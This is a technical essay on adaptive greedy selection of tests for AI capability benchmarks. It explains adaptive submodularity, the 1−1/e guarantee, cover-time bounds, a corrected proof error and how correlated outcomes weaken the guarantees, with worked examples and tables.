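# Adaptive greedy test selection for AI capability evaluations: when its guarantees hold and when correlated outcomes break them

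## How tests can be chosen one after another, and what "correlated" means

In adaptive test selection, an evaluator uses the results so far to choose an AI model's next test. Doctors do this when they order a second blood test based on the first, and computerised exams do it when they give a student a harder question after a correct answer. Language model developers still usually run a new model on every item in a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and report the average score.

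That gets expensive when each test is a long job. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, once costs several hundred dollars, and that one run of SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. Development teams repeat these runs after even minor changes to a model. Many therefore test on a smaller sample, but Huang, Zeng and colleagues warn in *ProEval* (2026) that this may give a less accurate score and miss rare but critical failures.

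Much of the testing is also redundant. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, cites evidence that for some widely used benchmarks, less than a fifth of the items gives nearly the same result as the full set. Some methods choose a small subset in advance, while adaptive methods choose each test based on earlier results. Adaptive testing takes longer because the tests run in sequence, and it can give two models different tests, which makes the models harder to compare.

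The simplest adaptive rule is the greedy one, which is to run the test with the largest expected gain, look at the result, and repeat. This rule is provably close to the best possible strategy under a condition called adaptive submodularity, which means roughly that a test's expected gain never rises as results come in. AI test results may well violate this condition, because they are noisy and tend to be correlated.

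### Probes, priors and policies

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define the problem in general terms that carry over to AI evaluation. A probe (or test) is one item the evaluator can run on the model: a question, a task or a whole benchmark. Running it reveals its outcome, usually pass or fail. The realization is the full list of outcomes that all the probes would give for this model. It is fixed before testing starts, but the evaluator does not know it. A hundred pass/fail probes allow 2^100 different realizations. The prior assigns a probability to each realization, so it determines both the pass rate of every probe and which probes tend to pass together. A policy is a rule that chooses the next probe, or stops, based on the outcomes so far.

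The evaluator also needs an objective f, a number that measures how much a set of probes has achieved under a given realization. Write S for the probes already run, ψ for their outcomes and Φ for the unknown realization. The expected gain of a further probe e is

Δ(e | ψ) = E[ f(S ∪ {e}, Φ) − f(S, Φ) | ψ ],

the average increase in the objective over all realizations that agree with the outcomes so far. The adaptive greedy policy then runs as follows.

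1. Start from the prior, with no outcomes.
2. Compute the expected gain of every probe not yet run.
3. Run the probe with the largest expected gain or, if probes differ in cost, the largest gain per unit of cost.
4. Record the outcome, discard the realizations that contradict it and rescale the probabilities of the rest.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out or the objective reaches a set level.

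Step 3 counts only the immediate gain, so a probe that is useless alone but valuable together with another gets no credit for that combined value. An evaluator short of time can also run probes in rounds. Each round is a batch chosen and run together, and the evaluator updates only between rounds.

Golovin and Krause take the prior as known, but for a new AI model someone has to build it, usually from the results of earlier models. In *BayesAME*, Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) assume that if earlier models scored alike on two groups of items, the new model probably will too. Huang and colleagues compute how the scores on each pair of questions varied together across earlier models. Such a prior is useful only if the new model resembles the old ones. Huang and colleagues therefore use only earlier models that behave like the new one, and give no estimate when they find fewer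 than three.

### What the evaluator wants to know

The objective depends on the purpose of the test. For someone looking for weak spots, the objective is the number of failures found, and the expected gain of a probe is the current probability that the model fails it. A developer who needs a stock of solved tasks would count passes instead and use the probability that the model passes.

Another purpose is to identify the model's profile. A profile is one possible underlying state of the model, such as a list of the skills it has. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillEval* that two models scoring 0.63 and 0.65 on a mathematics benchmark may differ widely in algebra and geometry, and they estimate profiles over 100 skills for 3,811 models. If a model either has a skill or lacks it, K skills give 2^K profiles, so twenty skills give more than a million. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed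 Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this growth as a severe computational obstacle.

Often the evaluator needs the answer to only one question, such as whether the model can repair software unaided, rather than the whole profile. This answer is called the target, and many profiles can share the same one. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, proved that a greedy rule that works well for finding the exact profile can use many more tests than necessary when only the target matters.

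The most common aim in the AI literature is to estimate the average score an AI model would get on the full benchmark. Cordero Encinar and colleagues define the gain of an item as the expected reduction in uncertainty about that average. Their statistical model is Gaussian, so when its parameters are held fixed, the reduction depends on which items the evaluator has run, not on how the AI model answered them. Huang and colleagues, who also use a Gaussian model, point out that an evaluator can therefore choose whole batches in advance. Choosing items adaptively then adds little, except through the parameters, which Cordero Encinar and colleagues re-estimate at intervals as scores come in.

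### Diminishing returns

The older idea behind adaptive submodularity concerns sets of tests picked without looking at any results. A function f on sets is submodular if, for every set A contained in a larger set B and every test e outside B,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B).

Adding a test to the smaller set helps at least as much as adding it to the larger one.

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) illustrates this with two near-duplicate chemistry benchmarks. Once the evaluator has picked one, the other adds little. Under one of the paper's objectives, facility location, each benchmark on the list gets a score equal to its highest correlation with any selected benchmark, and the objective is the sum of these scores. Suppose college chemistry and high-school chemistry correlate at 0.9, and a history test correlates with neither. With nothing selected, high-school chemistry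 adds 1.9, of which 1 is for itself and 0.9 is for college chemistry. If college chemistry is already selected, high-school chemistry adds only 0.1, because its own score rises from 0.9 to 1 and college chemistry's score is already 1. History adds 1 in either case, so the greedy rule takes one chemistry test and then history.

Some sensible objectives are not submodular. One example, as Smola notes, is the amount of variation in all scores that the selected benchmarks jointly explain, because a benchmark that explains little alone can explain more when combined with another.

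When the evaluator sees each outcome before picking the next test, the same correlation can lower a test's expected gain under one objective and raise it under another. Suppose the model has just failed college chemistry. For an evaluator estimating scores under Smola's objective, the high-school test has lost most of its value, as before. For an evaluator collecting failures, it has become more valuable, because the model will probably also fail a near-duplicate of a test it has failed.

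A guarantee for greedy selection depends on the prior as well as the goal. Golovin and Krause stress that the same objective can be adaptive submodular under one prior over outcomes but not under another. The claim that greedy testing is near-optimal for AI models is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the goal and the prior.

### Four profiles and two probes

In an invented example that shows the role of the prior, a model has one of four profiles, and the evaluator has two probes, A and B.

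| Profile | Probability | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | pass | pass |
| 2 | 0.05 | pass | fail |
| 3 | 0.05 | fail | pass |
| 4 | 0.45 | fail | fail |

Probe A passes under profiles 1 and 2, so its pass probability is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Probe B passes under profiles 1 and 3, which also gives 0.5. If the outcomes were independent, both probes would pass with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under this prior, both pass with probability 0.45, and the correlation between them is (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.8. A prior that gave each profile a probability of 0.25 would produce the same two pass rates with no correlation, so the two priors can't be distinguished by pass rates alone.

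### Three meanings of "correlated"

Whether two outcomes are correlated depends on what one already knows about the model. When one knows nothing about it, its test results are strongly correlated, largely because a good model tends to do well on everything. Smola analyzed the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found that two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variance. For 118 models on 114 more varied benchmarks, it took eight dimensions to account for the same share.

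Correlation that comes only from a shared ability disappears once that ability is known. Statisticians call this conditional independence, which means that, given some hidden variable, the outcome of one probe carries no further information about the outcome of another. Item response theory (IRT), the standard statistical model of exams, assumes conditional independence given ability. In the four-profile example, the hidden variable is the profile, which determines both outcomes, so no correlation remains once the profile is known.

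Real results often stay correlated across items even after accounting for ability. To detect this residual correlation, one subtracts from each outcome the pass probability that the model's estimated ability predicts, then checks whether the remainders are correlated across items. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two 70-billion-parameter models whose totals on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One is better at ordering adjectives, the other at logical deduction. The paper also compares two variants of a smaller model that differ by only four items on a task about humorous misspellings. One leads by about 30 percentage points where the correct option is A, and the other by about 35 where it is C. A single ability number per model cannot produce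 such reversals. Luo and colleagues picked these pairs as illustrations, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

Test results can also be dependent given the target, even when they are independent given the profile. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) gives a medical example. The results of different tests are independent given the patient's condition. But the doctor wants to know which treatment to give, and several conditions may call for the same treatment. Among patients who need that treatment, the results are still correlated because they carry information about which condition each patient has.

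The correlation between two probes depends on what is already known. In the four-profile example, let the target be whether the model passes both probes, so that profile 1 means "yes" and the other three mean "no". The three "no" profiles have a total probability of 0.55. Given a "no", the model passes each probe with probability 0.05 / 0.55, or 1/11, but never passes both. If the outcomes were independent, it would pass both in 1 of 121 cases, so the correlation is −0.1. The same two probes therefore have a correlation of 0.8 when nothing is known, none given the profile, and −0.1 given a "no". A proof that assumes "independent outcomes" has to specify what the outcomes are conditioned on.

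### Noise that averages out and noise that does not

In the example, a model with the right profile always passes. Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so the same model may pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions in the benchmark. Averaging repeat runs reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. When Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 predictions would make the two about equal, and extra runs after that would help little.

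A probe can also give the same wrong result every time it is run. For example, a capable model will fail a question on every run if the answer key is wrong. *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes* (2023) calls such errors persistent noise and treats them as the harder case, because an evaluator can remove independent noise by repeating a test many times but can't remove a persistent error that way. The persistent noise model is also more general, since it covers ordinary run-to-run noise if each rerun counts as a separate probe with its own entry in the realization.

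The only way to reduce persistent noise is to run different probes, and this works well only if their errors are unrelated. Chen and colleagues assume that the noise on one test is independent of the noise on another. A model that favours option A violates this assumption, because that preference helps or hurts it on many questions at once. The evaluator can restore independence by including the preference in the profile, much as Golovin and colleagues add a hidden variable to represent correlated noise, but each addition multiplies the number of profiles to tell apart.

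## Proofs for a fixed budget of tests

Suppose an evaluator can run at most k probes and wants the objective to be as large as possible at the end. Planning for every contingency in advance is feasible only in small cases. With 100 pass/fail probes and a budget of 20, an exact planner would have to find the best next step for more than 10^25 possible sets of results. Golovin and Krause proved that if the objective and the prior satisfy two conditions, an evaluator who looks only one probe ahead still reaches at least 63% of what the best plan achieves.

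### The two conditions

Both conditions concern the expected gain Δ(e | ψ). This is the average increase in the objective f from running another probe e, given the record ψ of the probes run so far and their outcomes. The objective is never negative.

The objective is adaptive monotone if Δ(e | ψ) ≥ 0 for every probe e and every record ψ that could occur. A single result may be disappointing, but running another probe never lowers the objective on average. The objective is adaptive submodular if

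Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ is a possible record that contains everything in ψ, and e is a probe that ψ′ does not yet include. In words, a probe's expected gain never rises as more outcomes come in.

The evaluator has run more probes at ψ′ than at ψ, and the probabilities of the remaining outcomes have shifted. Ordinary submodularity deals only with the added probes. The inequality must hold for every possible longer record, however improbable. If one probe has ten possible results, and another probe's gain falls after nine of them but rises after the tenth, the objective is not adaptive submodular, even if the gain falls on average.

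In their first paper on the subject, Golovin and Krause defined the property through decision trees. Under this definition, moving a layer of tests higher up the tree, so that the evaluator runs them earlier, must not reduce what they contribute. They proved that this is equivalent to the inequality above. If several objectives satisfy both conditions under the same prior, then any sum of them with non-negative weights also satisfies both, as does any one of them capped at a fixed maximum.

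### The 63% guarantee

Let f_avg(π) be the average value of the objective, over the prior, when the evaluator follows policy π. If f is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular under that prior, then

f_avg(greedy, k probes) ≥ (1 − 1/e) × f_avg(best policy, k probes).

Here e is about 2.718, so the factor 1 − 1/e is about 0.632. The guarantee compares greedy selection with the best adaptive policy, which may plan for every possible test result, not just with the best fixed list of k probes.

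The theorem extends a result that Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 for sets chosen without looking at any outcomes. Their result requires an objective that is monotone, submodular and zero for the empty set. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) describes functions with these properties as central to the analysis of greedy algorithms.

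The greedy policy can have a different budget from the policy it is compared with. With ℓ probes, it achieves at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/k) of the value of the best k-probe policy, which is 86% when ℓ = 2k and 95% when ℓ = 3k. For example, 15 greedy probes achieve at least 95% of the value of the best five-probe policy.

Greedy selection can miss the best set of tests, as an invented example shows. An evaluator wants two tasks that together exercise as many of eight skills as possible. Task A uses skills 1 to 4, task B uses skills 5 to 8, and task C uses skills 3 to 6. All three have an initial gain of 4, so the greedy rule may pick C first. Either remaining task then adds only 2, for a total of 6, while A and B together cover all 8. The greedy choice gets 75% of the best value, which is the minimum the proof guarantees when k = 2.

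Feige showed in 1998 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimal value by any fixed margin. This limit holds even when the outcomes are known in advance and the task is only to cover as many elements as possible with k sets.

In practice, greedy selection can do much better than its worst-case guarantee. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to medical images, where each probe checks whether a trained predictor reports a certain clinical finding. Its knee X-ray dataset has ten findings, few enough to compute the best policy exactly. Greedy selection came within 0.25% of that policy at every budget. Both policies took their prior from the same 1,203 images on which they were scored, so the experiment measures how much greedy selection loses when the prior is exactly right.

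### Why looking one probe ahead is enough

The proof compares the greedy policy with the best k-probe policy, π*. Let G_i be the greedy policy's average value after i probes, and let OPT be the average value of π*.

An evaluator who runs i greedy probes, ignores the results, and then carries out π* from the beginning runs every probe that π* would have run, plus perhaps some others. By adaptive monotonicity, the extra probes do not lower the average, so the combined run averages at least OPT. The π* part must therefore add at least OPT − G_i on average.

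There is also a limit on how much π* can add. Let ψ be the record after the greedy probes. When π* reaches a new probe e, the record contains ψ and possibly more results. By adaptive submodularity, the expected gain of e is no larger than it was at ψ, so it is at most the largest expected gain of any probe at ψ. Since π* runs at most k probes, its expected addition is at most k times that largest gain.

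The greedy policy takes the probe with the largest gain. Averaging over all the records it might have reached gives

G_{i+1} − G_i ≥ (OPT − G_i) / k.

Each greedy probe closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT. The gap is at most OPT at the start, because the objective is never negative, so after k probes it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times OPT, which is less than OPT/e for every k. With k = 5, the gap is at most 80% of OPT after one probe, then 64%, 51%, 41% and 33%, so the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67 of OPT. With k = 100, it achieves at least 0.634 of OPT, close to the limit of 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632.

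Adaptive monotonicity ensures that adding the greedy probes to π* does not lower its expected value. Adaptive submodularity lets gains computed now bound later gains. Without it, a probe that looks worthless at ψ could become valuable once π* has run a different one, so the largest current gain would not limit what π* could still add. The argument does not assume that outcomes are independent, so correlation matters only if it makes one of these two conditions fail.

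### Choosing a probe that is nearly the best

An evaluator may be unable to find the probe with the largest gain because there are too many to check or the gains are only estimates. Suppose the chosen probe always has at least 1/a of the largest gain available. Each step then closes at least 1/(ak) of the gap, and Golovin and Krause show that the factor becomes 1 − exp(−1/a). If each choice may be only half as good as the best one (a = 2), the guarantee drops to 0.39. Running twice as many probes brings it back to 0.63.

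A simple way to estimate a probe's gain is to draw many realizations that agree with the record, compute how much the probe would increase f under each, and average the results. If the chosen probe's true gain is always within a fixed amount ε of the largest, the policy loses at most a further kε. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues prove a version for estimates that may be off by ε in either direction. The further loss can then reach 2kε, because the best probe's gain may be underestimated by ε and a poorer probe's overestimated by ε.

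That term grows with the budget and can cancel much of the guarantee. If the best policy reaches a value of 1, k is 20 and ε is 0.01, the loss may be as large as 0.4, leaving a guarantee of only 0.23. On the knee X-rays the actual loss was far smaller. The learned estimates understated the objective by up to 4.4%, yet the policy using them reached at least 98.9% of the best value. A greedy rule only needs to rank the probes correctly, and an error that lowers all the gains together does not change the ranking.

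The diminishing-returns condition may also hold only approximately. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) proves a factor of 1 − exp(−γ), where γ measures how nearly the condition holds and equals 1 when it holds exactly.

When tests differ in cost, the original factor still applies to a policy that maximizes gain per unit of cost, provided that a test cut off by the budget is partly counted. Golovin and Krause count such a test with a probability equal to the fraction of its cost that the remaining budget covers. Suppose the budget is 100, a small test costs 1 and has a gain of 0.02, and a large one costs 100 and has a gain of 1. The small test has the better ratio, 0.02 against 0.01, so the greedy evaluator runs it first and has too little budget left to finish the large one. The theorem still counts the large test with probability 0.99, but an evaluator who cannot use an unfinished test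 ends up with a gain of only 0.02. The problem matters most when a single test can use up most of the budget.

### A bound the evaluator can compute during the run

The factor of 63% is the same for every problem, however easy, but the second step of the proof also gives a limit specific to the run in progress. After any record ψ, no policy with k further probes can add more, on average, than the sum of the k largest expected gains at ψ. The evaluator has usually computed these gains already to choose the next probe. If three probes remain and the largest gains are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, even perfect planning would add no more than 0.08 on average. This limit holds whatever rule chose the earlier probes.

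Adding the limit to the value reached so far gives an upper bound on the best policy's total value, but only if the objective satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, in which no possible outcome of a probe lowers the expected value. The evaluator gets a new bound after every probe. The lowest of these can fall below the true optimum, because each bound depends on the results that happened to come up and is valid only on average. Golovin and Krause therefore average the bounds.

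They tested this on records from 46 temperature sensors in a research laboratory and 357 traffic sensors along a Californian highway. The policy chose sensors one at a time, and each could turn out to be broken independently of the others. In these experiments, the computed bounds were tighter than the general 63% guarantee.

Diminishing gains also save computation. Since a probe's gain cannot rise, a value computed at an earlier step is still an upper limit on its current gain. The evaluator can therefore stop recomputing once one probe's updated gain exceeds the old values for all the others, because that probe must be the best. This shortcut made the selection 3.5 to 7 times faster on the temperature data and 30 to 38 times faster on the traffic data. If the objective is not adaptive submodular, an old value may be too low, and the shortcut can miss the best probe.

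### Independent outcomes

The simplest setting in which both conditions hold has independent outcomes, meaning that the model's results on some probes give no information about its results on others. The objective must also depend only on which probes the evaluator ran and their outcomes, and it must be monotone and submodular as a function of these probe–outcome pairs.

For example, suppose each passed task demonstrates a set of skills, and the objective is the number of skills demonstrated at least once. An unused task has the same chance of passing after a short record of results as after a longer record that contains it, because the extra results carry no information about the task. If the task passes, it adds at most as many new skills to the longer record as to the shorter one, since the extra results may already have demonstrated some of its skills. If it fails, it adds nothing to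 either record. The task's expected gain therefore cannot rise as the record grows.

If an evaluator only counts failures and the results are independent, the best policy is to run the k probes most likely to fail. The expected gain of each probe is its probability of failure, which earlier results do not change, so adapting to them does not help. Language models do not fit this case because their results are strongly correlated.

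### Ruling out profiles

The conditions can also hold when outcomes are strongly correlated. Suppose the evaluator wants to identify the model's profile, and each profile determines every outcome. Each result then rules out the profiles that contradict it, and the objective is the total prior probability of the profiles ruled out.

To find the gain of a probe, add up the prior probabilities of the profiles that are still possible and under which the model passes, and call the total P. Let F be the corresponding total for the profiles under which it fails. The model passes with probability P/(P + F), and a pass rules out F. It fails with probability F/(P + F), and a failure rules out P. The expected gain is therefore

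Δ = 2PF / (P + F).

This number increases with P and with F. As results come in, the evaluator removes profiles from the pool and never puts one back, so P and F never increase, and neither does the gain. The gain is also never negative, so both conditions hold. The argument works for any prior over profiles, and therefore for any pattern of correlation between probes. Golovin and Krause prove the same result for probes with more than two outcomes.

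In the four-profile example, A passes under profiles 1 and 2, and B passes under profiles 1 and 3. The gain of A depends on B as follows.

| Record | Profiles still possible | P for probe A | F for probe A | Gain of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B passed | 1, 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| B failed | 2, 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The gain of A falls from 0.50 to 0.09 whichever way B comes out. If all four profiles had a probability of 0.25, the two outcomes would be uncorrelated and the gain would fall only to 0.25. The correlation here makes the second probe less useful, because B has already revealed most of what A could, but it does not break the condition.

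The greedy rule is easy to apply in this setting because the total P + F is the same for every probe. The probe with the largest gain is therefore the one whose current pass probability is closest to one half. This method is called generalized binary search because each probe splits the remaining probability as evenly as possible.

The proof requires the evaluator to keep measuring gains in the original prior probability. Suppose P is 0.98 and F is 0.02 for some probe, which gives it a gain of about 0.04. Another result then removes most of the profiles and leaves 0.02 on each side. The probe's gain falls to 0.02 in the original units but rises to one half as a share of the remaining probability. Rescaling gains to the remaining probability multiplies them all by the same number, so the greedy rule still picks the same probe, but the rescaled objective is not adaptive submodular.

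The formula also requires test results without noise. If a model with the right skills can still fail by accident, a failure no longer rules out the profiles that have those skills.

### A share of the best value is not an error rate

The 63% guarantee is relative to the best achievable value and is not the share of verdicts that are correct. In the four-profile example, suppose the budget is one probe and the target is whether the model passes both A and B. Probes A and B have the same gain, so running B is optimal. If the model fails B, the answer is no. If it passes, profile 1 has a probability of 0.9, so the sensible verdict is yes, which is wrong one time in ten. Since the model passes B half the time, even an optimal policy gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases.

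The guarantee is also weak where an evaluator most wants precision. Suppose the best policy rules out 99% of the prior probability. The theorem ensures only that the greedy policy rules out about 63%, so 37% could remain. These figures are averages over the prior, so the result for a particular model may be much worse.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues point out that the theorem compares values after a fixed number of probes. It does not imply that the greedy policy reaches a set level of accuracy within k probes, and it does not cover a policy that stops early once confidence seems high. To limit diagnostic errors, they need a separate result based on the Gibbs error, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible verdicts. The chance that the most probable verdict is wrong never exceeds the Gibbs error. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the Gibbs error is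 0.18 and the chance of a wrong verdict is 0.1. If the Gibbs error at the end of testing is at most 5% on average, then at most 5% of the verdicts will be wrong, whatever rule the evaluator used to decide when to stop.

Like the theorem, this limit on errors assumes that the evaluator's probabilities are correct. Golovin and Krause allow for a wrong prior only when it distorts the gains by no more than a known factor, in which case the policy counts as approximately greedy. The theorem also doesn't apply to an objective that fails the diminishing-returns condition. Greedy selection by information gain has no general guarantee of this kind. In a simulation by Nahiduzzaman and colleagues, it reached only 37% to 66% of its own best value for budgets of two to seven probes.

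## Proofs about how many tests are needed to reach a set goal

Instead of fixing the budget, an evaluator can fix a value Q that the objective must reach and try to reach it with as few probes as possible on average. Q might be 100 demonstrated skills, or the value reached when only one profile remains. The adaptive greedy policy chooses probes as before and stops when it reaches Q. The bounds limit the ratio of its average number of probes to the best policy's, and this limit grows with the logarithm of Q. Researchers took more than a decade to prove this for correlated outcomes, because an argument about averages does not show that every run reaches Q.

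### The goal, the gap and the stopping rule

Golovin and Krause assume that running every probe would bring the objective to exactly Q for every realization. Otherwise, some runs could never reach Q. For example, an evaluator may want to collect 20 failures from a model that fails only 12 tasks.

The bounds also depend on η, the smallest amount by which an unfinished run can fall short of the goal Q, so any value above Q − η must equal Q. If the objective counts skills, η is 1. If the evaluator wants to identify one of m equally likely profiles by ruling out the rest, Q is 1 − 1/m and η is 1/m. The bounds depend on Q and η only through the ratio Q/η, which is m − 1 in the second example.

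The evaluator must also be able to tell when the goal has been reached. Suppose the goal is to run the task on which the model scores lowest. The evaluator may run that task first, but can't know this without learning more about the others. Golovin and Krause therefore count a run as finished only when the objective has reached its maximum under every realization that agrees with the record. They call a problem self-certifying if reaching the maximum under the true realization always means reaching it under every other realization that agrees with the record. A problem is self-certifying whenever its objective depends only on the outcomes seen and has the same maximum under every realization.

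### From a small average gap to a finished run

When the outcomes are known in advance, the logarithm comes from the fixed-budget argument. Each greedy test closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the goal Q, where k is the size of the smallest set that reaches Q. After about k × ln(Q/η) tests, the gap is smaller than η, the smallest nonzero gap possible, so it must be zero. Wolsey proved in 1982 that the greedy set is at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times as large as the smallest one. Dinur and Steurer showed in 2014 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can improve on the factor ln Q by a fixed proportion.

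With uncertain outcomes, the calculation bounds only the average gap. An average gap of η could mean that 99 runs in 100 have reached the goal while the other is still 100η short and may need many more probes.

One remedy is to continue until the average gap is too small for any run to be unfinished. Let δ be the probability of the least likely realization. A single unfinished realization would add at least δη to the average gap, so every run has finished once the average falls below δη. If the best policy always finishes within k probes, the greedy policy always finishes within k × (ln(Q/(δη)) + 1) probes. Golovin and Krause prove this worst-case bound for any objective that is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular.

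The factor grows as δ shrinks, and δ can be tiny. With Q = 100 and η = 1, the factor is about 19 when the least likely realization has probability δ = 10^−6. For 100 independent probes that each pass half the time, δ is 2^−100 and the factor is about 75 with the same Q and η.

### A flawed proof and its replacements

Golovin and Krause claimed in 2011 that the factor for the average number of probes was ln(Q/η) + 1 for self-certifying problems, the same as when the outcomes are known. Nan and Saligrama (2017) found an error in the proof in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*. For each realization, the proof takes the last record in the greedy run at which the expected value of the objective is still below some threshold, and then assumes that these records sort the realizations into separate groups.

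Their counterexample has five equally likely profiles and a threshold of 0.92. If the first probe comes out one way, profiles 1, 2 and 3 remain and the expected value is 0.68. The second probe then either identifies profile 2, which raises the value to 1, or leaves profiles 1 and 3, with a value of 0.88. For profile 2, the last record below the threshold leaves profiles 1, 2 and 3. For profiles 1 and 3, the last such record comes one probe later and leaves only those two. These groups overlap, so the proof counts the best policy's probes twice for profiles 1 and 3. The total is therefore larger than the policy's true average number of probes, but the proof requires the two to be equal.

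This showed that the proof was wrong but left open whether the theorem was true. Golovin and Krause's corrected 2017 version gave a weaker factor, (ln(Q/η) + 1)², and required two stronger conditions. First, no possible test outcome may lower the expected value of the objective. Second, a test must contribute at least as much in expectation when run earlier as when run later, even when both expectations are conditioned on all the outcomes in the longer record. An adaptive submodular objective meets the second condition if it is also submodular under each fixed realization.

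Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, returned to the two basic conditions and removed the square. If the best policy needs c* probes on average and there are n probes in all, the greedy policy needs at most

(c* + 1) × ln(nQ/η) + 1.

In these proofs, the greedy policy runs until the average gap is only η/n. By Markov's inequality, at most one run in n is then unfinished. Each unfinished run uses at most n probes, so together they add at most one probe to the average. This argument introduces the n inside the logarithm.

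*Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) removes the n from the factor, proving 4 × (1 + ln(Q/η)) however the outcomes are correlated. The objective must be adaptive submodular, depend only on the outcomes seen, and never fall as more are seen. These requirements are slightly stricter than Golovin and Krause's original ones.

The proof starts from the fact that the average length of a run is the sum, over all times t, of the probability that testing is still going on at t. Each greedy probe's score is its expected gain divided by the remaining distance to the goal, and also by the probe's cost if costs differ. Two facts about these scores give the bound.

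- In any one run, the actual gains divided by the remaining distances add up to at most L = 1 + ln(Q/η). Going from 0 to 3 in steps of 1, for example, gives 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 1.83, and L is about 2.10.
- If the greedy policy is still running at time t but the best policy would probably have finished by t/(2L), some available probe must have a high score. Otherwise, by adaptive submodularity, the best policy could not have gained enough in that time.

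If the greedy policy lagged too far behind, the sum of its scores would exceed the limit set by L. Al-Thani and colleagues also prove that the average squared cost is at most 27 × (1 + ln(Q/η))² times the lowest possible value. This helps evaluators who worry about occasional very long runs, which the average cost can hide.

### What correlation costs

The factor of 4 is unnecessary when outcomes are independent. In *A Tight Bound for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, Hellerstein, Kletenik and Parthasarathy (2021) proved that the greedy policy then achieves 1 + ln(Q/η), the bound Golovin and Krause had originally claimed. Earlier work on independent outcomes had implied a bound 56 times as large. The new proof relies heavily on independence, and Hellerstein and colleagues left the correlated case open.

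Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, showed that the same bound fails for correlated outcomes, even if the objective is adaptive submodular. Applied to AI tests, their example has an evaluator who wants to see one pass, so Q = 1. The model has each of four skills independently with probability 0.278. There are three tasks, and the model passes a task if it has at least one of that task's two skills.

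| Task | Passes if the model has | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | skill 1 or skill 2 | 1 |
| B | skill 3 or skill 4 | 1 |
| C | skill 1 or skill 3 | 1 |
| D | (always passes) | 3.6 |

The best order is A, B, D, stopping at the first pass, with an average cost of 2.50. A, B and C initially have the same chance of passing, so the greedy rule may pick C first. If C fails, the model lacks skills 1 and 3, and A and B each have only one skill left that could make them pass. The greedy policy runs both before D, and its average cost is 2.88, 15% more. This result depends on ties between probes, but small changes to the costs would force the same choices.

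Correlation causes the loss, because a failure on C makes both A and B less likely to pass. With independent outcomes and Q = 1, the factor 1 + ln Q is 1, so greedy selection is optimal. A computer search found a larger example in which the greedy policy needs 30% more tests than the best one. Harris and Nagarajan write this result as a factor of 1.3 × (1 + ln Q), but the logarithm is zero in their examples, so they prove a 30% loss at Q = 1 and do not establish the factor for large goals.

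The example also disproves the squared bound in Golovin and Krause's corrected theorem, at least for tests of unequal cost, because it meets the theorem's stronger conditions and (1 + ln 1)² is also 1.

If the objective is not adaptive submodular, correlation can increase the number of tests needed by much more. *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations* (Ghuge, Moondra and Singh, 2026) discusses collecting k passes from n probes under arbitrary correlation. It cites a 2019 proof that no adaptive method can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than n^0.16 if it consults the prior only a polynomial number of times. For 500 probes, n^0.16 is only about 2.7, so the result is mainly about how the problem scales.

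Ghuge and colleagues obtain a factor that grows only with log k when the correlation comes from independent hidden causes. In their basic model, each probe depends on two causes and counts as a hit if at least one is present. This fits an evaluator collecting failures on tasks that each need two skills, if the model fails whenever it lacks either one. Their method is more elaborate than greedy selection and probes recursively so that the unresolved causes stay independent. If tasks can need up to ρ skills, the factor grows with ρ² log k.

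### The bounds at Q = 100

Suppose an evaluator wants to see 100 skills demonstrated and has 500 probes of equal cost, and the best policy would need 10 probes on average. Since η = 1, the upper bounds are as follows.

| Proof | Setting | Bound on the average | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellerstein and colleagues | independent outcomes | (1 + ln Q) × c* | 56 |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular | (c* + 1) × ln(nQ) + 1 | 120 |
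| Al-Thani and colleagues | adaptive submodular, objective never falls | 4 × (1 + ln Q) × c* | 224 |
| Golovin and Krause, 2017 | stronger conditions, disproved for unequal costs | (1 + ln Q)² × c* | 314 |

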